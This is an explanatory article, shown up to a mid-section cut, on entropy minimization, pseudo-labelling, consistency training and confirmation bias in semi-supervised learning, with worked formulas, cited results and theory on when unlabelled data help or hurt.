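# Entropy minimization and confirmation bias in semi-supervised learning

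## What are entropy minimization, pseudo-labels and consistency training?

Semi-supervised learning means training a model on a small set of labelled examples together with a large set of unlabelled ones. In image classification, the standard case, a hospital might have a few hundred scans labelled with a diagnosis and fifty thousand unlabelled ones, because each diagnosis takes a doctor's time. Methods for using the unlabelled scans mostly combine a few ideas. Entropy minimization trains the model to make confident predictions on them. Pseudo-labelling treats the model's own predictions as if they were true labels. Consistency regularization, or consistency training, penalizes the model when its prediction changes under an alteration that should make no difference, such as a shift of a few pixels. Because these methods don't use correct labels for the unlabelled examples, they share a risk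 called confirmation bias, in which the model fits its own wrong predictions and grows more certain of them.

Self-training, in which a model trains repeatedly on its own pseudo-labels, dates to the 1960s, according to course slides from the University of Washington. Grandvalet and Bengio proposed the entropy term in 2004 in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, and Lee (2013) brought pseudo-labels to deep neural networks in *Pseudo-Label*. From 2019 on, methods such as MixMatch combined confident pseudo-labels with consistency training, and *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) later combined them in a simpler way. In language models, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) used a consistency term and a confidence term to read answers to yes-no questions from a model's internal activations, without training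 on labels.

### Predictions and their entropy

A classifier takes an input and returns a probability for each class, and the probabilities sum to one. Given a photograph and the classes cat and dog, an output of (0.9, 0.1) puts 90% on cat. The largest probability is the model's confidence. Training on labelled examples usually uses the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class. If the photograph shows a cat, the loss for (0.9, 0.1) is −ln 0.9 = 0.105; if it shows a dog, the loss is −ln 0.1 = 2.303. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the average loss. This loss can't be computed for an unlabelled photograph because the correct class isn't given, so any training signal from it has to come from somewhere else.

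One source is the shape of the data. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, illustrate this with a toy problem in which two classes form two crescents and only a few points have labels. A small network that learns from the labelled points alone draws a boundary that ignores the crescents. The unlabelled points show where the crescents run, so a semi-supervised method can bend the boundary to follow the gap between them. This works only if that gap also separates the classes. The general condition, that class boundaries run through regions with few data points, is called the cluster assumption.

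Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ over $K$ classes it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k ,$$

and with the natural logarithm its unit is the nat. With two classes, an even split of (0.5, 0.5) has an entropy of 0.693 nats, the highest possible value. The prediction (0.9, 0.1) has 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats, and (0.99, 0.01) has 0.056. A prediction with all its probability on one class has zero.

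Entropy minimization adds the average entropy of the predictions on unlabelled examples, multiplied by a weight, to the training loss. Grandvalet and Bengio based it on the assumption that classes overlap little. As Oliver and colleagues note, the term favours confident predictions whatever the class: (0.1, 0.9) has the same entropy as (0.9, 0.1), 0.325 nats. For two classes with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, let $z = \log(p/(1-p))$. The derivative of the entropy with respect to $z$ is $-z\,p(1-p)$, so a training step that lowers the entropy raises $z$ if $z$ is positive and lowers it if $z$ is negative. Probability therefore moves toward whichever class is ahead, however small its lead, and does not move at an exact tie.

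### Hard and soft pseudo-labels

A pseudo-label is the model's own prediction, used in place of a true label. A hard pseudo-label keeps only the top class, so (0.9, 0.1) becomes (1, 0). A soft pseudo-label keeps the probabilities as they are. Several methods "sharpen" the prediction, which moves it part of the way from soft to hard.

Training on a hard target raises the model's confidence, because the loss is 0.105 for the prediction (0.9, 0.1) but 0.010 for (0.99, 0.01). For this reason, Lee described his method as in effect equivalent to entropy minimization. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, training on 600 labelled digits alone gave an average entropy of 0.0349 on the unlabelled digits and a test error of 8.57%. Adding pseudo-labels lowered these to 0.0067 and 5.03%. If a soft target is the model's own prediction on the same input, held fixed, the two match and the gradient is zero.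 Soft pseudo-labels therefore need an addition such as an altered input, a target from an earlier stage of training, or a separate entropy term. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), Arazo, Ortego and colleagues found that soft labels did better than hard ones in their setting. They refreshed the labels once per pass through the data and added an entropy term to keep the network from stalling on vague predictions.

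Classical self-training is a loop. The model trains on the labelled set, assigns pseudo-labels to the unlabelled examples on which it is most confident, adds these to the labelled set, and repeats until no candidates are left. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) explain in *Self-Training* that the loop adds only a portion each time because, if every unlabelled example were pseudo-labelled in the first round, the new classifier would perform just as the old one did. Selecting by confidence is meant to add the pseudo-labels most likely to be correct first, on the assumption that a classifier makes most of its mistakes near its decision boundary.

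### Consistency between two passes

The simplest consistency method is the Π-model of Laine and Aila (2016), from *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*. The network processes every image twice. Each pass randomly shifts or flips the image and applies dropout, which switches off a random part of the network during training, so the two predictions differ. The loss is the squared difference between them, averaged over the classes. If one pass gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.6, 0.4), each probability differs by 0.3 and the loss is 0.09. This loss needs no label, so it applies to all images, and labelled images also get the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen (2016), in *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, had proposed much the same loss a few months earlier, with four or five passes and a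 penalty on every pair. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, took one of the two predictions from a second copy of the network, whose weights are a running average of the first copy's weights. Such an average tends to predict better than the latest weights.

Laine and Aila reported that the Π-model cut the error on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, from 34.85% to 12.36% with 4,000 labels. Oliver and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different network and tuned the labels-only baseline as much as the semi-supervised methods, with 1,000 trials each. Their baseline had an error of only 20.26%, which the Π-model cut to 16.37% and pseudo-labelling to 17.78%. The unlabelled images do help, but a good part of the original gain came from a weak baseline.

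### Why consistency alone is not enough

A model that outputs (0.5, 0.5) for every image has zero consistency loss, because its predictions never change when an image is shifted or flipped. Yet those predictions give no information about the images. Sajjadi and colleagues noted that their consistency loss compares predictions with one another and doesn't restrict any single one, so a prediction may turn out to be "a trivial solution". They added a second loss that pushes each prediction toward exactly one class.

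Labelled examples make the danger smaller than the argument suggests. A model that gave each of ten classes the same probability would have a loss of ln 10 = 2.303 on every labelled example, so training would move it away from that solution. In Sajjadi and colleagues' tests on MNIST with 100 labels, the consistency loss alone cut the error from 5.44% to 0.76%. Adding the second loss brought it to 0.55%, a further drop well within the spread between runs. However, Laine and Aila found that if the weight on the consistency loss rose too fast early in training, the network easily got stuck in a state with "no meaningful classification of the data", so they raised the weight slowly from zero.

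Without labels, consistency training does not rule out the noncommittal solution, and the method of Burns and colleagues is a simple example. They turn each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and one answering "no", and train a small classifier to give each statement a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$. The two should sum to one, so the consistency loss is $(p^+ - (1 - p^-))^2$. This loss is zero when both probabilities are 0.5, so they add a confidence loss, $\min(p^+, p^-)^2$, which is small when at least one of the probabilities is near zero.

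| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows score the same on consistency alone. The last row, in which the classifier rejects both "yes" and "no", scores best on confidence alone. The sum of the two avoids both problems, but it scores the second and third rows equally. Those rows give opposite answers to the same question, so one of them is wrong.

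### The general objective

Most of the methods above are versions of one formula. In the form that Sohn and colleagues gave it, slightly simplified, the loss on one batch of examples is

$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\mathrm{CE}\big(y_i,\,p(x_i)\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big(\max q_j \ge \tau\big)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\hat q_j,\,p(u_j')\big)$$

where

- $x_i$ and $y_i$ are a labelled input and its true label, and $B$ is the number of labelled inputs in the batch;
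- $p(\cdot)$ is the model's predicted distribution over classes, and $\mathrm{CE}(a,b) = -\sum_k a_k \ln b_k$ is the cross-entropy between a target $a$ and a prediction $b$;
- $u_j$ is an unlabelled input, $M$ is the number of them in the batch, and $u_j'$ is an altered copy of $u_j$;
- $q_j = p(u_j)$ is the prediction on the unlabelled input, and $\hat q_j$ is the pseudo-label made from it;
- $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not;
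- $\tau$ is the confidence threshold, the probability that the top class must reach before the example counts;
- $\lambda$ is the unlabelled weight.

The total loss is the labelled loss plus $\lambda$ times an unlabelled loss, which counts only inputs whose top predicted probability is at least $\tau$. Sohn and colleagues used $\tau$ = 0.95 and $\lambda$ = 1 on nearly all their datasets. At that threshold, a prediction of (0.99, 0.01) becomes a target and a prediction of (0.9, 0.1) contributes nothing. The unlabelled loss is a sum divided by all $M$ unlabelled inputs, including those below the threshold, so it stays small early in training, when few predictions reach 0.95.

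The older methods can be obtained by choosing different targets, inputs and filters. The Π-model also replaces the cross-entropy with a squared difference, and in entropy minimization the target changes with the prediction instead of staying fixed.

| Method | Target for an unlabelled input | Where the model must match it | Which examples count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimization | its current prediction, soft | same input | all |
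| Pseudo-Label | its top class | same input | all |
| Π-model | prediction from another pass, soft | second random alteration | all |
| FixMatch | top class on a lightly altered copy | heavily altered copy | confidence of 0.95 or more |

Lee's formula for pseudo-labelling has no confidence threshold. The threshold became part of the standard description later, and both Oliver and colleagues and Sohn and colleagues include it. Sohn and colleagues used the same code to compare pseudo-labelling, the Π-model (a consistency method) and FixMatch, which combines the two approaches. On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, the error was 49.78% for pseudo-labelling, 54.26% for the Π-model and 5.07% for FixMatch. Some of that gap is due to FixMatch's heavy distortions, which the Π-model in the comparison did not use, so the figures do not isolate the effect of combining the two approaches.

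### Confident errors

The same formula allows confirmation bias. Suppose an unlabelled photograph shows a dog, but the model gives cat a probability of 0.97 and dog 0.03. Because 0.97 exceeds the threshold of 0.95, "cat" becomes the target. If the model gives cat only 0.6 on a distorted copy of the photograph, the loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.511, and the next training step raises the probability of cat. If the photograph had been labelled "dog", the loss on the original prediction would have been −ln 0.03 = 3.51, and the step would have lowered the probability of cat. A correct prediction of cat with the same probabilities would produce the same terms in the unlabelled loss, so the confidence that removes the noncommittal solution lowers the loss for errors as much as for correct answers.

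A model can lower both the consistency loss and the entropy to nearly zero by predicting "cat" with 99% confidence for every photograph. This is called collapse. The 50/50 model also gives every photograph the same prediction, but without confidence.

Tarvainen and Valpola described a model that acts as its own teacher, learning from targets that it generates and that may well be wrong. If these targets carry too much weight, the penalty for departing from them exceeds the penalty for misclassifying labelled examples, and the model stops learning anything new. Arazo and colleagues define confirmation bias as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels, and add that the resulting model tends to resist later changes. Correction has to come from the labelled examples, which can be scarce in each training step. With 500 labels on CIFAR-10 and random batches of 100 images, they point out, a step includes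 about one labelled image.

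## Why should a model's own confidence say anything about the right answer?

Entropy minimization helps only if the class the model already favours is usually the right one. Grandvalet and Bengio gave the standard argument for expecting this. They began by showing that, without an extra assumption, unlabelled examples have no effect on a classifier.

### An unlabelled example adds nothing to the likelihood

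Maximum likelihood picks the parameters $\theta$ under which the observed labels are most probable. Let $f_k(x;\theta)$ be the model's probability for class $k$ given input $x$. For example $i$, let $z_{ik}$ be 1 if class $k$ is still possible given what the annotator recorded, and 0 if not. A labelled example has a single 1, and an unlabelled example has a 1 for every class. Leaving out a term that does not depend on the classifier, the log-likelihood is

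$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_{ik}\, f_k(x_i;\theta)\Big).$$

For a labelled example, the inner sum is the probability of the correct class, so its logarithm is minus the cross-entropy loss. For an unlabelled example, the inner sum runs over all the classes, so it equals 1 for every $\theta$ and its logarithm is 0. If a hospital scan has no diagnosis, we know only that the patient has one of the possible conditions, and every classifier already gives that a probability of 1. Adding fifty thousand such scans doesn't change the best $\theta$.

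The derivation assumes that, for a given input, the chance of a missing label does not depend on the true class. If doctors tended to leave one disease undiagnosed, a missing label would be evidence of that disease. Grandvalet and Bengio also cite Seeger's Bayesian version of the argument: if prior beliefs about which inputs occur are independent of prior beliefs about how classes depend on inputs, seeing more inputs cannot change beliefs about how classes depend on them. *A Unified Framework for Semiparametrically Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) proves a similar result, that unlabelled data can never improve an efficient supervised estimator of a well-specified parameter. "Well-specified" means roughly that the assumed relation between input and label has the correct form.

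### Assuming that classes overlap little

Any benefit must therefore come from an assumption that links the inputs' positions to their classes. Grandvalet and Bengio assumed that the classes overlap little, and measured overlap by the entropy of the class given the input. They based this assumption on older results for data drawn from a known family of distributions, where unlabelled examples carry less information the more the classes overlap.

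For example, a sheet of paper might have two round clouds of dots side by side, with a nearly empty strip between them. A dot near the top of the left cloud is labelled "cat", a dot near the bottom of the right cloud is labelled "dog", and the rest are unlabelled. A vertical line down the strip separates the two labelled dots, but so does a horizontal line that cuts both clouds in half, so we can't choose between the lines from the labels alone.

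Entropy distinguishes the two lines. Suppose the log-odds of a prediction grow by 2 for each unit of distance from the line. A dot 3 units away then gets a probability of 0.998 for its predicted class and an entropy of 0.017 nats, while a dot half a unit away gets 0.73 and 0.58 nats. Entropy minimization therefore favors the vertical line, which is far from most dots, over the horizontal line, which runs through the densest part of both clouds. This is the right choice under the cluster assumption. But if the dots are photographs to be classified as cats or dogs, the clouds might be indoor and outdoor scenes, with cats above the horizontal line and dogs below it in both. The vertical line would then be wrong about half the time, with high confidence.

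To turn the assumption into a training objective, Grandvalet and Bengio wrote it as a prior, a probability distribution over parameters that holds before any labels come in. They required the entropy $H$ to have some small average value $c$ and chose the least committal prior that meets this requirement, which is

$$P(\theta) \propto \exp(-\lambda H).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, the number that enforces the constraint. A smaller $c$ goes with a larger $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ expresses how strongly the modeller believes that the classes are separate. Replacing the true average entropy with its sum over the training points, taking the logarithm of the prior and adding the log-likelihood gives the criterion to maximize:

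$$C(\theta,\lambda) = \sum_{i\ \text{labelled}} \ln f_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j\ \text{unlabelled}} \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x_j)\ln f_k(x_j).$$

The second sum is minus the entropy on the unlabelled points. One extra nat of entropy on an unlabelled point has the same effect on the objective as $\lambda$ extra nats of loss on a labelled one. Both parts are sums, whereas the general objective in the previous section uses averages, so with a hundred unlabelled points per labelled one, $\lambda$ = 1 here corresponds to an unlabelled weight of 100 there.

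Grandvalet and Bengio also added a smoothness penalty to limit how sharply predictions can change. Without it, a boundary that wiggles between the data points could make every prediction confident regardless of how much the classes truly overlap. Even with the penalty, confidence after training isn't a reliable probability. In their longer 2004 report, *Learning from Partial Labels with Minimum Entropy*, they acknowledge that the criterion drives predictions "toward over-confidence", but argue that it may improve the boundary even though the probabilities are biased. For two classes that a straight line can separate, they sketch a proof that the boundary approaches the line farthest from the nearest points, labelled or unlabelled, as the smoothness penalty shrinks to zero.

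### Self-training and pseudo-labels as special cases

Setting $\lambda$ = 1 gives classical self-training. The reason is easiest to see from expectation–maximization (EM), a standard procedure that alternates between guessing the missing labels and refitting the model. If the guess for an unlabelled point is a distribution $q$ over classes, the point contributes

$$\sum_k q_k \ln f_k + H(q)$$

to the quantity that EM maximizes. With $q = f$ the first term is minus the entropy of $f$ and the second is plus the entropy of $f$, so they cancel and the point contributes zero, as before. Self-training, in an analysis by Amini and Gallinari that Grandvalet and Bengio cite, drops the second term. What remains is minus the entropy with a coefficient of one. Self-training thus counts a guess as if someone had observed it and makes no allowance for its uncertainty.

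Grandvalet and Bengio expected a smaller $\lambda$ to limit the influence of the unlabelled points and to allow a gradual start. For simple models such as logistic regression, the labelled part of the criterion has a single peak that an optimizer can find. The entropy term adds others, because a group of unlabelled points can settle on either side of the boundary. If $\lambda$ starts near 0 and rises slowly, the labelled points determine the boundary first. Grandvalet and Bengio expected this to steer the optimizer away from poor solutions, but they did not guarantee that it would reach the best one. Lee later adopted the idea, using a weight that starts at zero and increases during training.

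Lee also matched his weight term by term to $\lambda$. The equivalence he claimed is close but inexact with hard pseudo-labels. The loss on an unlabelled point is $-\ln \max_k f_k$, a quantity known as the min-entropy, which *Segmentation with mixed supervision* (2021) compares with the ordinary entropy. The min-entropy is never the larger of the two. For two classes both raise the log-odds of the leading class, but with different force:

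| Probability of leading class | Pull from entropy | Pull from hard pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.010 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.097 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.198 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.045 | 0.01 |

The pull is the size of the derivative of each loss with respect to the log-odds. When the model is nearly undecided, the pull of a hard pseudo-label is about fifty times that of the entropy term. *Segmentation with mixed supervision*, a paper on labelling the pixels of an image, argues that because of this difference, hard pseudo-labels reinforce uncertain guesses early in training and can cause errors that training does not recover from. The entropy term performed better in its experiments. A confidence threshold addresses the same problem by discarding the predictions in the top rows of the table.

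*Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020) proves that one variant of pseudo-labelling is exactly equivalent to entropy minimization, with the same parameters at every step. That variant therefore fails whenever entropy minimization does. From one starting classifier in that paper, entropy minimization lowered accuracy on the new data to 67%.

*Semi-supervised learning objectives as log-likelihoods in a generative model of data curation* (2020) offers a way around the zero-likelihood result. Suppose that people built a dataset by asking $S$ annotators about each image and keeping only the images on which all of them agreed. If each annotator picks class $k$ with probability $p_k$, the chance of agreement is $\sum_k p_k^S$. An image in such a dataset carries information even without its label, because its presence means that the annotators agreed. The logarithm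 of the chance of agreement is at least $-(S-1)H(p)$ and at least $S \ln \max_k p_k$. Entropy minimization raises the first bound, and pseudo-labelling raises the second. With two annotators and a prediction of (0.9, 0.1), the log-probability of agreement is −0.198, and the bounds are −0.325 and −0.211. The argument fits benchmarks whose unlabelled images went through the same selection as the labelled ones. Images straight from a camera or a web crawl did not, so for them the argument gives no reason to expect a gain.

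### What the 2004 experiments found

Grandvalet and Bengio tested the criterion on artificial data in which the cluster assumption held. Each class was a round Gaussian cloud in 50 dimensions, and they varied the distance between the clouds so that the best possible classifier would have an error rate between 1% and 20%. They combined five distances with 50, 100 or 200 labels and with 1 to 100 times as many unlabelled points, for a total of 75 setups, and drew ten training sets for each. They fitted logistic regression with and without the entropy term. They also used EM to fit a Gaussian mixture, which models how the points of each class are spread.

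| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture fitted by EM | 15.6% |
| Logistic regression, labelled points only | 14.9% |
| Logistic regression with entropy term | 14.1% |
| Logistic regression, all points labelled | 10.4% |
| Best possible classifier | 7.7% |

The first three averages have a margin of 0.3 points. The entropy term closed less than a fifth of the gap between having a few labels and having all of them. The gains came mostly where the classes were well separated, as the theory predicts. The mixture did worse than the entropy method on average because it has far more parameters to estimate, even though it had the correct form and EM started from the true parameters. It did better only when there were 100 unlabelled points per label.

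When 2% of the points were outliers with a much larger spread, the mixture model did worse than plain logistic regression at every sample size. The entropy method still improved as unlabelled points were added.

The last artificial test broke the cluster assumption. The points again formed two clouds, but the true boundary cut each cloud through its middle. The mixture's error rose steadily with the number of unlabelled points. The entropy method did about as well as training on labels alone, because Grandvalet and Bengio chose $\lambda$ by ten-fold cross-validation. For each candidate value, they trained on nine tenths of the labelled points and measured the error on the remaining tenth, repeating this until each tenth had been held out once. Values that pulled the boundary into the empty strip between the clouds gave high error on the held-out labels, so the procedure chose a $\lambda$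 close to zero.

The labels provided this check, because the entropy term has the same form whether or not classes follow the clouds, and on its own it would still have favoured the strip. The check is coarse. With 50 labels, an error rate near 10% has a standard error of about 4 points. That is precise enough to reject a boundary that is wrong half the time, but not to detect an entropy term that raises the error rate by one or two points.

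The one test on real data was inconclusive. Grandvalet and Bengio took 375 photographs of faces showing seven expressions and labelled a tenth of them. Logistic regression had an error rate of 53.6%. Adding the entropy term lowered it to 52.0%, but this difference was within the variation between runs. People misclassify about 20% of the same photographs.

### When unlabelled data raise the error

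The mixture's failures had a general explanation by then. In 2003 Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo, in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models and Bayesian Networks*, studied generative models, which describe how the inputs of each class arise. In these models the probability of an input depends on $\theta$, so unlabelled points do affect the likelihood. If a fraction $\beta$ of the examples is labelled, the estimate approaches, as the data grow, the value of $\theta$ that maximizes

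$$\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\ln p(y,x\mid\theta)] + (1-\beta)\, \mathbb{E}[\ln p(x\mid\theta)].$$

The first term is the supervised learning objective, and the second measures how well the model fits the inputs alone. If the model family contains the true distribution, the same $\theta$ maximizes both, and unlabelled data help by reducing the variance of the estimate. If it doesn't, different values of $\theta$ can maximize the two terms, and adding unlabelled points then moves the estimate from the supervised solution toward the unsupervised one. When the unsupervised solution classifies worse, the error rises and stays higher however much unlabelled data is added, whereas more labelled data would have lowered it.

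Their example has two Gaussian classes, one of which has correlated features. The model wrongly assumes that the features are independent in both classes and estimates only how common each class is. With labelled data, it estimates the class share correctly, at 3 in 5. When it is fitted to the unlabelled points, it makes up for the missing correlation by changing its estimate of the class shares, which moves the boundary further from the best straight line.

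The same thing happened on real data. With 30 labelled records from the UCI Adult dataset, adding unlabelled records improved a simple classifier, but with larger labelled sets it made the classifier worse. On another UCI dataset, with 100 labelled and 43,400 unlabelled examples, the error rose steadily as weight shifted from the labelled to the unlabelled data. Cozman and colleagues found that unlabelled data tends to help when there are many features and few labels, as is often the case in text and image classification, because the drop in variance outweighs the added bias. They conjectured that any method that uses unlabelled data, including entropy-based ones, can lose accuracy when its assumptions are wrong. They also suggested that a few hundred well-chosen labels may help more than thousands of unlabelled examples.

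Ben-David, Lu and Pál asked in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (2008) how much a learner could gain from unlabeled data without any assumption about the labels. They let the learner know the exact distribution of the inputs, which no real method does. In their simplest case, each input is a number and the correct rule is "positive up to some cut-off". To get the error below 1% with 95% confidence, a learner with only labels needs at most 300 of them. A learner that also knows the distribution needs at most 185 if it places its cut-off halfway, measured by probability, between the highest positive and the lowest negative example. For very small errors, they proved that no method can save more than about half of the labels. Stretching or squeezing the number line turns any smooth distribution into a uniform one, and a cut-off remains a cut-off. So in the worst case, a gap in the data gives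 no clue to where the classes divide.

They conjectured that the gain from unlabelled data is at most a constant factor for every type of classifier. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013) examined that conjecture in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* and argued against the belief that the saving is marginal. *Unlabeled data*, a study with finite-sample error bounds, describes large classes of problems on which semi-supervised learning does much better than supervised learning. Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019) still described the conditions for such gains as "not fully understood yet" in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* According to *Relatively Smart* (2026), unlabelled data do not improve worst-case error rates when the distribution can be anything, but they can help greatly for particular distributions, or when the inputs and the true rule are assumed to be compatible.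 *Relatively Smart II* (2026) leaves open how many labels they can save.

The cluster assumption is one such compatibility condition. In its strong form, every dense region has a single best label. Ben-David and colleagues show that under this condition, unlabelled data can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor equal to the number of input dimensions. That factor is 3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, so the bound leaves room for large gains in image classification.

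The looser form, in which each class merely forms its own cloud, is less safe. Ben-David and colleagues give examples on the number line:

- Two Gaussian classes with standard deviation 1 and centres at 0 and 2 merge into a single hump. The best cut-off is at 1, which is the densest point.
- When one class is wider than the other, the emptiest point between them lies away from the best cut-off. In one such case, cutting there makes about a quarter more mistakes.
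- With two triangular distributions the emptiest point can double the error.

In each case, an ordinary learner with enough labels would find the better cut-off. Ben-David and colleagues add that these assumptions come with no reliable way to check whether they hold in a given problem. The 2004 experiments used the error on held-out labels as the check.

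## When does self-training lock in mistakes, and when does it correct them?

The loss on unlabelled examples pushes each prediction further toward its most probable class, even when that class is wrong. But self-training often produces a model more accurate than its own pseudo-labels. Whether it corrects mistakes or locks them in depends mostly on where the wrong pseudo-labels lie among the correct ones.

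### One prediction on its own

Take one unlabelled photograph and two classes, and let $p$ be the probability of the class in the lead. Its log-odds $z$ are the gap between the two classes' logits, the raw scores that the network computes first. The derivative of the entropy $H$ from the first section follows from the chain rule:

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = \frac{dH}{dp}\cdot\frac{dp}{dz} = \ln\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot p(1-p) = -z\,p(1-p).$$

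A training step moves $z$ against this derivative, so it widens the gap by an amount proportional to $z\,p(1-p)$. For a hard pseudo-label, the step is $1-p$. If an annotator had labeled the photograph as the other class, the loss would be $-\ln(1-p)$ and the step would be $-p$.

| Probability of favoured class | Gap $z$ | Step from entropy | Step from hard pseudo-label | Step from a true label for the other class |
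|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | +0.05 | +0.45 | −0.55 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | +0.14 | +0.05 | −0.95 |

Each entropy step widens the logit gap, which makes the next step larger until $p$ reaches about 0.82. After that, the steps shrink. With the same small learning rate, a hard pseudo-label moves a prediction from 0.55 to 0.60 about six times as fast as the entropy term does.

Hard labels produce the largest updates on the model's least confident predictions. If the model's confidence matches its accuracy, these are also the predictions most often wrong, with 45% of guesses wrong at 0.55 confidence and 5% at 0.95. A confidence threshold discards the low-confidence predictions, but the remaining updates can still be large. FixMatch takes the label from a lightly altered copy of the input and trains on a heavily altered one. If the model gives the target class a probability of 0.6 on the heavily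 altered copy, the loss gradient on that class's logit has magnitude 0.4.

Kang and Guo (2026) prove in *CAMA* that, with more than two classes, an entropy-minimization step raises the largest logit the most. If the model favours the same class for every image in a batch, its predictions for the whole batch can collapse onto that class.

### Why a wrong prediction can still change

Neither unlabelled loss can reverse a prediction by acting on that photograph alone, since $z$ only grows. A reversal has to come from other examples, and it can, because the same parameters produce every prediction. In a linear classifier the gap for an input $x$ is $z = w \cdot x$, where $w$ is a list of weights. A step of size $s_i$ on example $i$, at learning rate $\eta$, adds $\eta s_i x_i$ to the weights. The gap for another example $j$ then changes by

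$$\Delta z_j = \eta\, s_i\, (x_i \cdot x_j).$$

Two similar photographs have a large product $x_i \cdot x_j$, so a training step on one changes the prediction on the other by nearly as much as it changes its own. In a neural network, the same formula holds approximately, with the gradients of the two outputs in place of $x_i$ and $x_j$.

Suppose there are thirty unlabelled photographs of cats in three groups of ten: cats indoors, cats in gardens and cats in snow. The photographs within a group are so alike that the model gives them all the same prediction, while training on one group has no effect on the others. An earlier model has labelled nine of the thirty "dog". If $k$ of the ten photographs in a group have the pseudo-label "cat", the steps balance when

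$$k(1-p) = (10-k)\,p,$$

where $p$ is now the probability of cat, and so training settles at $p = k/10$.

| Where the errors lie | Wrong pseudo-labels per group | Probability of cat after training | Wrong after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 3, 3, 3 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0 of 30 |
| Clustered in snow | 0, 0, 9 | 1, 1, 0.1 | 10 of 30 |

Both cases start at 70% accuracy. When the errors are scattered, every group has seven correct labels and three wrong ones, so relabelling corrects all nine errors. When they are clustered, the snow group has nine wrong labels and only one correct one, so relabelling makes that one wrong too, and no "cat" labels remain in the group to correct the errors in later rounds. The model ends up correct with 0.7 confidence in the scattered case and wrong with 0.9 confidence in the snow group, so a confidence threshold of 0.8 would discard the correct predictions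 and keep the wrong ones.

A labelled photograph can correct the snow group if its weight is large enough. If we add one labelled cat to each group, each of the three labelled photographs counts as much as $10/\lambda$ unlabelled ones, because the general objective averages the labelled and unlabelled examples separately. At an unlabelled weight of $\lambda = 1$, the probability of cat in the snow group settles at 11/20 = 0.55, and the next relabelling corrects all ten photographs. At $\lambda = 2$, it settles at 6/15 = 0.4, and the group stays wrong.

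The example works only if the model cannot treat near-identical photographs differently. A network flexible enough to fit each photograph separately could reproduce all thirty pseudo-labels, including the wrong ones, and relabelling would then change nothing.

### Randomly flipped labels

Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024), in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, study training sets in which each label flips to the wrong class with the same probability, independently of the others. They train a linear classifier on these noisy labels, use it to relabel the same data with hard labels, and train a second classifier on the new labels. They prove that the second classifier is more accurate than the first when the labels are noisy enough and the dataset is large enough for the first classifier to learn something, but below an upper limit that depends on the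 number of features. The benefit grows with the noise and with the distance between the classes.

In one simulation with well-separated classes, retraining on the first classifier's predicted labels raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67%. With the same noise and number of examples but classes that lay close together, it gave no improvement. The errors in the original labels were scattered, whereas the first classifier errs most often near its decision boundary. Few points lie there when the classes are far apart, so the new labels are much cleaner than the old ones, but errors accumulate there when the classes are close together.

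In real self-training, the labels come from a model. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) argue against treating these labels as noisy copies of the truth, because no random process corrupts them. The labelling model gets the same inputs wrong every time. A guarantee for self-training therefore needs an assumption about where those inputs lie.

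### The expansion condition

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, supplied one. For each image $x$, let $\mathcal{B}(x)$ be the set of points within a small distance of some permitted alteration of $x$, such as a shift. Two images are neighbours if their sets overlap. Let $N(V)$ be the set of all neighbours of the images in $V$, and $P_i(V)$ the share of class $i$ that lies in $V$. A class expands by a factor $c$ if, for every set $V$ up to a certain size,

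$$P_i(N(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\}.$$

In words, the neighbours of any small part of a class make up at least $c$ times as much of the class as the part itself. A small, isolated pocket of images breaks the condition. In the example above, the nine wrong photographs in the snow group have only that group of ten as neighbours, a factor of 1.1. When the errors are scattered, the three wrong photographs in each group also have ten neighbours, a factor of 3.3. (Wei and colleagues note that the condition can be relaxed to sets of wrongly labelled examples, which is the version this comparison uses.)

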